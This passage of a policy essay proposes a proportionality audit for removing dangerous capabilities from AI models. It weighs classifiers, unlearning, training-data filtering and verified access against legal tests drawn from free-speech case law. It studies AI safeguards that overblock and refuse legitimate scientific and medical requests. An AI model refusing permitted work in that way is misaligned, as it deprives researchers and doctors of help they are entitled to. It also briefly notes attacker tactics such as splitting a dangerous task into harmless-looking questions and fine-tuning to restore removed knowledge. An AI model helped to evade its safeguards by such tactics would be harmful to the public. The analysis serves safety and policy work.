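Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Ashcroft*, pointed out that parents could already buy filters and that children were still seeing pornography. Filters cost about $40, needed parents who were willing and able to supervise, and did nothing on a friend's computer. He thought the real choice was between filters alone and filters plus age checks.

This objection matters for AI because developers usually combine several safeguards. The auditor can answer it by comparing the combinations. If a model already has refusal training, she compares refusal training plus a broad classifier with refusal training plus a narrow one. The comparison then includes what refusal training contributes, and the developer still has to justify using the broader classifier.

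Breyer also complained that no government could disprove "the existence of magic solutions." Congress could in theory give every family a free computer with a filter and send federal employees to train the parents. He quoted Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote in 1979 that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of a slightly less drastic option in almost any case, and so find a reason to strike the law down.

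Blackmun nonetheless agreed with the result in the case where he wrote this. According to MTSU's *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party (1979)*, a small party needed more signatures to run a candidate for mayor of Chicago than for statewide office. Illinois already used a milder rule for the larger election, so nobody had to imagine one.

The proposed audit makes the same distinction. An alternative counts as available if a developer has already used it, or if researchers have tested it on a comparable model and the developer could adopt it within a stated period. Other ideas go on a list of things to test. The list has to lead to actual tests, because a developer that never runs an easy one is in the position of Massachusetts, which said that other methods had failed without having seriously tried them.

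A less restrictive option can also become available over time. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Claude Fable 5 by weeks or months. By early August 2026, two months after launch, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, spelled out harmless uses in detail and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It is less clear whether the narrower classifier gave the same protection. Anthropic says it still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which could describe a classifier that catches 99% of such requests or one that catches 90%.

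### Running the comparison

The fourth step of the audit turns the legal rule into a procedure.

1. Fix the protection level, meaning the share of hazardous attempts that the safeguards must stop, for each kind of attacker in the hazard specification. Also fix a tolerance, which is how much less protection an alternative may give and still count as equal.
2. List the available alternatives, including combinations.
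3. Run the same tests on each one. These cover hazardous attempts, wrongful blocks and lost knowledge.
4. Drop every measure that falls below the required protection by more than the tolerance.
5. Reject any remaining measure that another one matches at a lower collateral loss and a cost the developer can bear.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer uses a broad classifier that stops 95% of hazardous attempts. The developer sets 95% as the required level, with a tolerance of two percentage points, so an alternative must stop at least 93%. Losses are measured in legitimate requests lost per month.

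| Measure | Hazardous attempts stopped | Requests wrongly blocked | Requests answered much worse | Total loss | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad classifier | 95% | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | None |
| Narrow classifier with verified access | 94% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $3 million |
| Virology module deleted for everyone | 90% | 0 | 800 | 800 | $1 million |

Deleting the module does the least damage but gives too little protection. The narrow classifier is within the tolerance and loses 60% fewer legitimate requests than the broad one. If the developer can afford $3 million, it should switch.

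The developer would have chosen the module with a tolerance of five points, but kept the broad classifier with a tolerance of zero. The developer should therefore set the tolerance before seeing any results and justify it by the severity of the harm. For a virus that could start a pandemic, the tolerance may have to be close to zero.

Combining safeguards can also change the result. If deleting the module stopped 90% of the attempts that got past the narrow classifier, the two together would stop 99.4% of attempts and lose at most 2,800 legitimate requests, beating the broad classifier on both measures. But attackers who can get past one safeguard may also be better at getting past another, so the developer has to test the combination.

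Random variation in test results complicates the comparison. Suppose testers make 1,000 hazardous attempts against each classifier. The broad one does better by one point, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 3 points. Under *Ashcroft*, the developer would lose, because it has not proved the narrow classifier less effective. If the rule instead required proof that the narrow classifier was within the tolerance, the broad one would stay, because the true gap could be three points. With 5,000 attempts against each, the interval shrinks to between 0.1 and 1.9 points, so the narrow classifier is within the tolerance whichever side has the burden of proof.

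Courts put the burden of proof on the government partly because wrongly restricting speech seriously harms the speaker. Wrongly allowing a capability that helps someone build biological weapons could do more harm. The proposed audit therefore lets a developer keep the broader measure while the evidence is uncertain, but only until a fixed date. Usually only the developer can run the larger test, so if it hasn't done so by that date, the uncertainty counts against the developer.

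*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) already comes close to this procedure, comparing unlearning methods at similar levels of forgetting. The paper's own method, LOCUS, starts with pairs of harmful and harmless questions on the same topic. It swaps the model's internal signals between the two questions to find which parts of the network carry the dangerous ability. It then changes only those parts, and avoids the kinds of change that would affect general tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

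| Method | Average score on hazardous questions | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference (ascent plus training on retained text) | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Changing internal representations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

If an auditor had required a hazardous score of 40% or less, with a tolerance of two points, the third method would be ruled out. LOCUS would be preferable to the other two because it loses only 4.2% of general ability, compared with 12.6% for gradient ascent.

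Das and Roy also varied how much of the model LOCUS could edit. Editing 1% of the parameters lowered the hazardous score to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of the model's general ability. Editing 5% lowered the score to 38.8% but kept only 91.8%. Lowering the score by those further 2.4 points more than doubled the loss of general ability. With the same two-point tolerance, the smaller edit would be enough, so the developer could not justify the larger one.

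However, general tests such as MMLU can miss damage to neighboring subjects, so these figures are not enough to tell how much biology or chemistry the model lost. Enough retraining also partly restored the dangerous abilities.

### Keeping the knowledge out during training

Developers of the largest models already filter some training data. In the most detailed public test of this, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

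The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for words on a blocklist, which another AI model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these words to need further review. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

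The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. In the main phase of training, both removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, the strong filter did the same and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter used the classifier and removed 4.96%. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects with either filter. When the test of hazardous knowledge did not include answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance.

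The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text in 10,000 steps, and they withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of these later safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool, so a developer that gives its model web access would need another safeguard.

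Filtering training data can also overblock. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Some of the harmless documents it flags probably concern the subjects that doctors and vaccine researchers need most.

Shilov and colleagues try to reduce this problem with selective gradient masking, which the entanglement experiment used to vary how much biology overlapped with other knowledge. They reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject and sort the training text into three groups.

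- Text that is clearly on the subject can change only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly on something else passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- Doubtful text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. This has an advantage over filtering when a dangerous document is put in the doubtful group by mistake. A filter leaves that document in the training data, and the model learns from it. With masking, the reserved part already specializes in that subject, so it tends to absorb most of what the model learns from the document, and the developer deletes that too.

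The team first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the model's Spanish. When they deliberately mislabeled some of the Spanish text, masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did but left its English slightly worse. They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The same was true at any given level of ability in the neighboring subjects.

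This precision slowed training by about 6%. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the masked model's knowledge, about the same as for the strict filter, but 13 million to undo the unlearning method RMU.

Filtering and masking produce one reduced model for everybody. The removable modules described earlier, from GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), let a developer choose which capabilities each customer gets. In the realistic experiment, the four modules held virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. A developer could give a hospital the virology module but not the cybersecurity one, and do the opposite for a network security company.

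Anthropic reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, without lowering general performance. Switching a module on or off made more difference in larger models. But Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

### Protecting neighboring knowledge during unlearning

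Retraining an existing model may be too expensive to count as a workable alternative. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a way to make a model unlearn a subject while keeping it useful for the most closely related legitimate work.

Inside a model, each layer receives a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. Ronchetti first gives the model harmless questions that closely resemble the dangerous ones, such as questions about verifying a software patch instead of exploiting the flaw. He records h for each and finds the main directions in which these signals lie. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the formula

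P = I − VVᵀ

gives a projection that deletes them. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped.) When unlearning changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output becomes

Wh + ΔW(Ph)

A signal that lies entirely in the protected directions has Ph = 0, so the change has no effect on it.

For example, suppose the harmless questions all produce the signal (1, 0). The projection then turns any signal (a, b) into (0, b). A dangerous question with the signal (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6), which leaves a large part of the signal for the developer to use. If the dangerous signal is (0.98, 0.2), only (0, 0.2) is left. The method can therefore change less of a dangerous request's signal when the request closely resembles legitimate work.

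Real layers have thousands of dimensions. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 95% of the variation in the harmless signals took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. But the results varied widely between models. One version of the method cut Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but cut Gemma-3-4B's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both models still answered all the matching harmless questions correctly.

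The other version edits the weights in a single step. It lowered Gemma's score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 41.1% to 39.1%, and Granite's from 38.4% to 31.5%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the edit removed roughly an eighth of Gemma's hazardous knowledge and half of Granite's. A developer could truthfully report that the Gemma edit caused almost no collateral loss, but it also gave almost no protection, so it would probably be eliminated at the fourth stage of the comparison.

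The mathematical guarantee also covers only signals like those from the chosen harmless questions. If a developer picks questions about patches and leaves out malware analysis, the guarantee does not protect malware analysts. The auditor should draw the harmless questions from the tasks that the hazard specification exempts.

The table sets these methods side by side. The retraining tests used different models and attacks, so the figures do not rank the methods.

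| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Resistance to retraining | Cost or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | Held out for up to 10,000 steps | No loss seen on unrelated subjects |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | 92 million tokens to restore | About 6% slower training |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Similar to filtering | No loss of general performance |
| Orthogonal boundary unlearning | 4 billion | Held out for 100 steps | At most 0.4% of matching harmless answers lost |
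| LOCUS | 8 billion | Slowed recovery without preventing it | About 4% to 5% of general ability lost |

These models are all small by current standards. But leading developers increasingly filter their training data, as Shilov and colleagues note, so an auditor could reasonably ask a developer why it did not filter more precisely. She could not yet treat the other methods as available replacements for the developer's classifier, but she could ask the developer to try them on a mid-sized model before its next large training run.

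### Letting verified users through

A developer can also keep the block and exempt the people it trusts. American law offers some support for this. As Corn-Revere explains, the Supreme Court upheld the library filter law in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003) partly because an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that a library that could not turn the filter off might face a new challenge.

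In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The six justices in the majority applied intermediate scrutiny because they thought the law burdened adults only incidentally. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters at home would work less well, as the government had to in 2004. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

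Almost any adult could pass the check in either case, since a library user only had to ask and a visitor to a Texas website only had to prove their age. A scheme that admits only professional biologists turns away many adults with legitimate questions, so these decisions support it less strongly than they support a simple identity check.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking both the request and the user. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. In his biology example, anyone could get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul argues that a classifier cannot tell from the words alone whether a question about which viral features antibodies recognize comes from a vaccine designer or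 an attacker. Checking the user also makes it harder for an attacker to get forbidden information by splitting a request into ordinary-looking questions.

If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, users gain an option and lose nothing. A developer that blocks all of biology and then exempts verified scientists has improved on its original rule, but that rule may have been far too broad. The auditor should compare the developer's scheme with a narrower block that has the same exemption.

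Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals versions of its Claude models with looser biology safeguards, so at least a large company can offer verified access instead of removing the capability.

Wybitul puts the cost of a standard identity check at under $2 per user. He also estimates that even a badly designed system, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries would include nearly everything that some virologists ask. In a month with a million requests, 8,500 would require verification, more than the 5,000 that the illustrative broad classifier wrongly blocks.

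Money is also the smallest part of the burden on users. The trial court in the *Mukasey* litigation found that many people refuse to identify themselves online because they value their privacy or fear fraud, and that requiring identification would drive many of them away. On this evidence, the Third Circuit agreed that age checks would discourage lawful speech. An AI developer would learn more than a website does, since it could link a scientist's name to months of unpublished ideas. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends tools that let a company study its logs without exposing individual users. An outside body could also check the scientist and tell the developer only that she qualifies.

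A delay can do as much harm as a refusal. A doctor with a very sick patient cannot wait two weeks for approval, so the developer should publish how long its decisions take and offer a faster route for urgent clinical work.

People without an institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers, students and journalists, are the most likely to be left out. Some countries do not issue the relevant certificates. Wybitul suggests manual approval in such cases, which is fairer but slower and more expensive.

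An auditor can estimate the share of lost legitimate use that verified access restores. Suppose that, of 1,000 virologists with legitimate questions, 600 have the required credentials, 80% of those apply, and the developer approves 90% of the applicants. Then 432 get access, or about 43%. If they send a typical number of requests, verification restores 43% of what the group lost. In the earlier example, the narrow classifier wrongly blocked about 3,500 requests before anyone was verified. At this rate, verified access restored about 1,500 of them, which left the 2,000 in the table. If the developer had assumed that every legitimate user would be verified, it would have reported no loss.

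Verification can also let the wrong people through. The trial court in *Mukasey* found that the services then available checked whether the details were genuine, but not whether they belonged to the person typing them, so children could get through with a parent's name and address. An attacker could borrow or steal a scientist's account, and a few real scientists may themselves be dangerous. The developer should therefore include verified accounts in its tests of hazardous attempts, and keep a narrower block on the most dangerous tasks for all users.

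## Decide how much remaining loss is acceptable

In the worked example, the developer chose a narrow classifier with verified access, and legitimate users still lost 2,000 requests a month. No other available measure gave enough protection at a lower loss. Someone still has to decide whether the protection is worth that loss. American free speech tests are little help with this question because they focus on whether a rule could have been narrower, but Canadian courts consider it as a separate step.

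### How courts weigh a burden against a benefit

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986) involved a man caught with a small amount of a narcotic. The law presumed that anyone who possessed narcotics meant to sell them, so he had to prove that he did not. The Court held that this violated his right to be presumed innocent. But Canada's constitution allows reasonable limits on rights, so the judges also had to say what makes a limit reasonable. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to that part of the constitution, sets out the test they created:

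1. The goal must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. The limit must have a rational connection to the goal.
3. The limit must impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary.
4. The benefits of the limit must outweigh its harmful effects.

The government has to prove all four. In *Oakes* it failed on the second. Fighting the drug trade was important enough, but possessing a small amount of a drug does not show an intention to sell it.

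An auditor has now covered the first three parts. The hazard specification states the goal, the tests of uplift check the connection, and the comparison of alternatives looks for unnecessary loss. Canadian judges use something like the audit's tolerance. They will consider an alternative that achieves the goal "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to exactly the same degree.

A court takes full account of how badly the measure hurts people only in the fourth part. A restriction can be important, effective and as narrow as possible, and still do too much harm. According to Department of Justice Canada, the Supreme Court has reached that result in only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016). Parliament had let judges ban people convicted of sexual offenses against children from unsupervised contact with anyone under 16, and from using the Internet, even if they had committed the crime before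 the law changed. The Court rejected the backdated contact ban because its extra benefit was small and speculative. It accepted the backdated Internet ban, which responded to new dangers from fast-changing technology.

One failure in about four decades could mean that a measure which survives an honest search for alternatives usually justifies the loss it causes. It could also mean that judges would rather find a flaw in a law's design than tell a legislature its priorities are wrong. An auditor may be just as reluctant to tell a developer that, which is a good reason to make the weighing a separate, required step.

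Turkish judges did skip it in a case about a blocked website. Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on a site hosted by Google Sites. In 2009 a court ordered a different site on the service blocked for allegedly insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The agency in charge of blocking asked to block all of Google Sites instead, and the court agreed that nothing narrower would work. Yıldırım could no longer open his own site.

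In *Ahmet Yildirim v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Yildirim. A Turkish court had ordered a website block on a government agency's recommendation, without checking whether a narrower block was possible or considering how much innocent material would disappear. The European judges found a violation because Turkish law had not made such a block foreseeable and did not require a judge to ask whether it was necessary. They did not decide whether the block was disproportionate. A developer that never weighs the loss of legitimate use makes the same mistake, even if its classifier later turns out to be justified.

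One of the judges added a list of European standards on filtering. They include assessing a filter before and during its use and giving access to people who can show a legitimate need for blocked material, particularly for research.

The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, later dealt with filters that block uploads automatically. A 2019 EU directive made large content-sharing platforms liable for pirated material unless they used "best efforts" to keep it off their sites. In practice they had to scan uploads automatically, and at the hearing nobody defending the directive could name another way. Poland argued that the filters would also block lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations.

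In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, largely because of its safeguards. A platform only has to try its best to stop unlawful uploads, but it must actually avoid blocking lawful ones. Users can complain, and a person must review the decision. The court said people need such safeguards even more when a machine makes the decision. It also cited an earlier ruling against filters that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material.

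A biology classifier could hardly meet that standard. The standard makes sense for copyright because mistakes can be repaired. If a filter misses a pirated film, the owner can demand its removal and sue for damages, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. The complaint procedure is easier to borrow, since having people review disputed blocks reduces protection only slightly.

### Whether American courts now do the same

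Valeska argues that intermediate scrutiny in the United States has become a form of proportionality review. Part of the evidence is how often challengers won in the 434 appeal decisions mentioned earlier, compared with how often they won in an older study by Ashutosh Bhagwat.

| Type of rule | Challengers won, 1983–2005 | Challengers won, 2006–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that ignore the content of speech | 19% | 35% |
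| Limits on advertising and other commercial speech | 39% | 55% |
| Limits on public employees' speech | 50% | 46% |
| Rules on adult businesses, aimed at nearby crime and decay | 35% | 24% |
| All cases | 27% | 40% |

Challengers' win rate rose overall but fell in two of the categories. It also peaked early, at 43% of cases from 2006 to 2015, then dropped to 36% from 2016 to 2025. Valeska suggests that governments may have learned to write narrower laws and collect better evidence, so that fewer laws deserved to fail. That is plausible, but then either a rise or a fall in the win rate would fit the theory. The study acknowledges that the numbers cannot separate the effect of a stricter method from that of a change in the kinds of cases that reach court.

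The judges' reasoning is better evidence. Oklahoma City banned people from standing on many of the strips between traffic lanes, where some held signs or asked for money, and said it wanted to prevent accidents. In *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020), a federal appeals court noted that the city could not identify any pedestrian injured there, and asked why it had not limited the ban to the most dangerous strips or the busiest hours.

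The court examined the evidence and alternatives carefully, but it did not need to decide whether the benefits of a well-designed ban would have outweighed its harms. The four steps that Valeska recommends end with the alternatives, so they don't cover that question separately either. For this last part of the weighing, an auditor has to look to *Oakes*, which gives no numbers.

### A threshold for one request

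A developer has to choose a number, because a safety classifier typically gives each request a score and the developer sets the score at which blocking begins. Elementary decision theory shows what that choice implies.

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm prevented by blocking a harmful request, and B the benefit lost by blocking a legitimate one. Blocking prevents an expected harm of pH and has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The developer should therefore block when

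pH > (1 − p)B

which is the same as

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, so the developer should block a type of request even if 9,999 out of 10,000 people who send it are harmless. The next table shows how the threshold changes with H.

| H as a multiple of B | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
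| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In the illustrative month, the broad classifier blocked 95 hazardous requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Using it is better than having no classifier if H is more than about 53 times B, so the high overblocking rates calculated earlier don't prove that the classifier is bad.

But the developer also had a narrow classifier with verified access. Out of 100 hazardous attempts, the broad classifier stopped 95 and the narrow one 94, so the broad one stopped one more attempt but blocked 3,000 more legitimate requests. Ignoring the narrow option's extra running cost, the broad classifier is worth choosing only if H is more than 3,000 times B. If H is 1,000 times B, the broad classifier is much better than none but worse than the narrow one. A developer that defends a safeguard by its total benefit can hide this, so the auditor should always ask how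 much blocking the least suspicious group of requests adds to that benefit.

The formula assumes, among other things, that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. To check a score that is supposed to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, specialists would have to label about 100,000 requests with that score to find ten harmful ones. Few developers could do this, so in practice a very low threshold is based on a guess about the classifier's accuracy.

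H is also easy to overstate, because it is the harm that the block prevents, not the harm of the whole disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a man-made epidemic would cost $1 trillion and a legitimate answer is worth $10 to the person who asks. If answering one harmful request raises the chance of the epidemic by one in ten million, H is $100,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. If it raises the chance by only one in a billion, perhaps because the same answer is in a textbook, H is $1,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 100. The developer should therefore block far more in the first case, even though the disaster is the same in both.

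B also varies, since an answer may be worth 50 times as much to a vaccine researcher as to a curious student. With H still at 10,000 times the student's benefit, the researcher's threshold rises to about 1 in 200. A developer that cannot tell the two apart has to use one threshold for both, but verified access lets it use a separate threshold for each. Verification also lowers p for the people who pass.

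If a weaker model answers flagged requests, a legitimate user loses only part of B, which justifies flagging more requests. The developer must then reduce H as well, because an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer.

Finally, the formula treats each request separately. An attacker can split a dangerous task into twenty questions that each look harmless, and a developer that scores them one at a time will underestimate the danger. In such cases, the developer needs to estimate p and H for a whole conversation or account.

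### When the possible harm is enormous

A critic can object that this rule can justify any restriction. If a developer says that a pandemic might kill millions and sets H at a billion times B, the threshold drops to one in a billion. Few questions about biology are that safe, so the developer could use the rule to justify blocking even the definition of protein.

Part of the answer is that H often has no effect on which measure is better. The total cost of a safeguard is

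(harmful requests missed × H) + (legitimate requests blocked × B)

If two classifiers each miss five harmful requests, the expected harm from those misses is the same for both, however severe the harm from each miss. The better classifier is the one that blocks fewer legitimate requests. So a developer cannot use the severity of a pandemic to excuse careless labeling, a badly trained filter or a refusal to try a milder measure that works equally well.

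The developer also has to support its figure with evidence of uplift, because H is zero if the model's answer does not make the disaster more likely.

These replies fail when the protection is unequal. The developer accepted the narrow classifier's extra miss because it fell within the tolerance, but if H is large enough, even one extra miss is unacceptable. By choosing the narrow classifier, the developer implied that H was at most 3,000 times B, even if no one had considered the ratio. A developer that accepts the tolerance and then claims a far larger H contradicts itself, and the auditor should ask the developer which figure it believes.

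Evidence of uplift is also limited. A laboratory trial may detect a large effect on beginners, but no trial can rule out a one-in-ten-million increase in the chance of a pandemic. An increase that small still matters, because if a pandemic costs a trillion dollars, it adds $100,000 in expected losses. Someone has to estimate the probability by judgment, and reasonable people will disagree by factors of a hundred or more.

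The auditor can at least make the judgment visible by calculating the smallest H that would justify the threshold in use, rather than asking the developer for H. She can then check whether the developer acts on that figure elsewhere. Valeska would have courts check whether a government addresses the same harm evenhandedly in comparable settings. Similarly, a developer that blocks one-in-a-million risks in its chat product but ignores much larger ones in its coding tool probably does not believe the H that its threshold implies.

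### Which mistakes to prefer

The formula gives equal weight to a unit of harm and a unit of lost benefit. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that the law should not do this with speech. Courts will always make mistakes, sometimes punishing speech that deserves protection and sometimes leaving harmful speech unpunished. Schauer thought the first kind of mistake was worse because the First Amendment gives speech a special value. He therefore wanted courts to design rules that make such mistakes rarer, even if more harmful speech goes unpunished. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt and accept that some guilty people will go free.

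An auditor can add this preference to the formula by multiplying B by a weight. If a wrongful block counts ten times as much, and H is 10,000 times B, the threshold rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That would release many legitimate requests, but the developer would still block requests that are 99.8% likely to be harmless. Schauer developed his argument for problems such as libel and obscenity, where the harm from speech is limited and a preference for speech can decide close cases. The harm from a catastrophe can be large enough to outweigh almost any fixed weight.

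The U.S. Supreme Court has also become suspicious of precautions added to other precautions. *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) concerned a federal law that let candidates who lent money to their own campaigns recover no more than $250,000 of it from donations made after the election, because donors might use such gifts to buy favors from the winner. Senator Cruz lent his campaign $260,000 and sued. Donors could already give no more than $2,900 per election, and that cap was itself a precaution, since most donations are not bribes. Six justices struck down the repayment limit, treating "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis" as a sign that a rule may be unnecessary. The three dissenters thought the added danger was real, because money given after the election repays the winner personally.

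A safety margin, such as the one Anthropic used for Fable 5, is the same kind of double precaution. Blocking dangerous questions is already a precaution, because most people who ask about dangerous viruses mean no harm. The margin adds a second one by also blocking questions that are probably not dangerous.

The formula shows when the extra layer is worthwhile. If H is 10,000 times B and a request has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, the developer should block it. Now suppose the developer also monitors accounts, which would stop nine out of ten attackers in time. Blocking the request then prevents only a tenth as much harm, so the threshold for blocking rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the developer should answer. A developer that calculates each layer's benefit as if the others did not exist will count the same protection several times.

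Still, the case for extra layers is strong when a mistake cannot be undone. A developer that blocks too much this month can relax the classifier next month, having lost a month of legitimate use, but if it blocks too little, it may have no chance to correct the error. The monitoring may also fail against the most skilled attackers, who are the most likely to get past the classifier. The justices in *Cruz* did not face this problem, because a corrupt senator can be investigated, prosecuted or voted out.

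This argument supports a temporary margin better than a permanent one. A developer learns from each month of use, so its reason for caution should weaken unless the evidence confirms the danger. Some lost benefits can't be recovered either, for instance when a refusal delays the diagnosis of a dying patient.

Social media companies have faced the same choice. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that nobody can moderate billions of posts without error, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Within about a month, its automated systems were obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. Facebook could have adjusted its filter to reduce either problem, but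 only by making the other worse.

During the pandemic, the platforms openly accepted more mistakes than usual because they thought not acting would be worse. Douek sees this as just an exaggerated form of what they always do. The companies should therefore be candid about their error rates and explain how they balance the interests involved, since there is often no correct answer that would earn the public's trust.

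The mask ban also shows how a reasonable preference can become outdated. Many experts were recommending masks well before Facebook relaxed the ban in June, shortly after the World Health Organization changed its advice. A developer that prefers wrongful blocks to missed attacks should say in advance what evidence would change that preference and who will look for it.

### A proposed scale for the strictness of review

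Small losses need less scrutiny than large ones. Similarly, Simon Fraser University's summary of the last part of the *Oakes* test says that the more severe a measure's harmful effects are, the more important its objective must be. The proposed scale below applies that idea to capability removal, though no court or regulator uses it. The auditor gives the collateral loss zero to two points in each column and adds up the points.

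| Points | Severity: what an affected user typically loses | Breadth: legitimate requests affected in the worst-hit group | Reversibility: time needed to restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some quality or convenience | Under 1% | Up to a day |
| 1 | Hours of work | 1% to 10% | Up to three months |
| 2 | A project, or a patient's treatment | Over 10% | Longer, or never |

The total determines how much the developer has to prove and who must agree.

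| Total | Level of review | What the developer must show | Who approves | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Light | A written reason and both error rates | The product team | After a year |
| 2–3 | Intermediate | Also, that it tested substantially milder measures and had good reasons to reject them | A senior employee outside the product team | After six months |
| 4–6 | Strict | Also, that no available measure within the tolerance causes less loss, and that the protection is worth what remains | An independent reviewer | After three months, or the block ends |

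The illustrative broad classifier blocked 20% of infectious disease researchers' legitimate requests, so it scores two points for breadth. If each refusal delays a researcher by a few hours, it scores one more for severity. It scores none for reversibility because the developer can loosen it for one account within a day. The total is three points, so the review is intermediate. If the same classifier often refused doctors' urgent questions about patients, it would score two points for severity and the review would become strict.

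Filtering virology out of the training data of an open-weight model could score five, with one point for severity, two for breadth and two for reversibility. A three-month deadline has no effect once the developer has published the weights, because the model will still lack the knowledge after the approval expires. The independent reviewer would have to approve the filter before training starts.

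Adding the points treats the three columns as interchangeable, and the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. An organization that adopts the scale should try it on past decisions and adjust it if the results look absurd. It should then settle the cut-offs before scoring a new removal, so that the developer can't move them to get an easier review.

The scale deliberately leaves out the size of the danger, because if graver dangers led to lighter review, the most restrictive safeguards would get the least attention. Valeska criticizes the U.S. Supreme Court for something like this in a 2025 case about TikTok, the video service used by 170 million Americans. Congress feared that China could exploit users' data, so it ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the service or close it in the United States. The Court accepted Congress's prediction without evidence that China had already exploited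 the data. Valeska can defend trusting the government's forecast of a secret threat, but not the Court's brief treatment of milder options, such as storing the data in the United States under outside supervision. The government then let TikTok's Chinese owner keep control for more than a year past the deadline.

The same distinction applies to a developer. A threat of biological weapons can justify relying on a forecast of H when no experiment could measure it, but the developer still has to test a narrower classifier, because it can do so without waiting for an attack. If the developer cannot disclose some evidence for security reasons, it should state which part of the review this affects and carry out the rest in full.

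## The audit record, applied to Claude Fable 5

The proposed audit ends with a written record of seven findings that an outsider can check. The first step produces two findings, because a developer can define a harm well and still fail to reduce it. The other steps produce one each.

| Finding | Evidence required | Who must supply it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | A hazard specification that names the tasks, the attacker and the uplift that justifies a block | The developer writes it; outside specialists check that they read it the same way | It names a subject instead of tasks, or lists nothing to leave alone |
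| Harm reduced | Success at the forbidden tasks before and after the removal, compared with the best other tools | The developer; independent testers repeat the work if the harm would be grave | The removal barely hinders someone who has those other tools |
| Wrongful blocks counted | False-positive and overblocking rates from real requests, for each group of users | The developer opens its logs; specialists outside the product team label the requests | The developer has only complaints, benchmark scores or a total number of blocks |
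| Adjacent knowledge measured | Scores on adjacent data before and after, at a stated level of forgetting | The developer | The developer tested only general ability |
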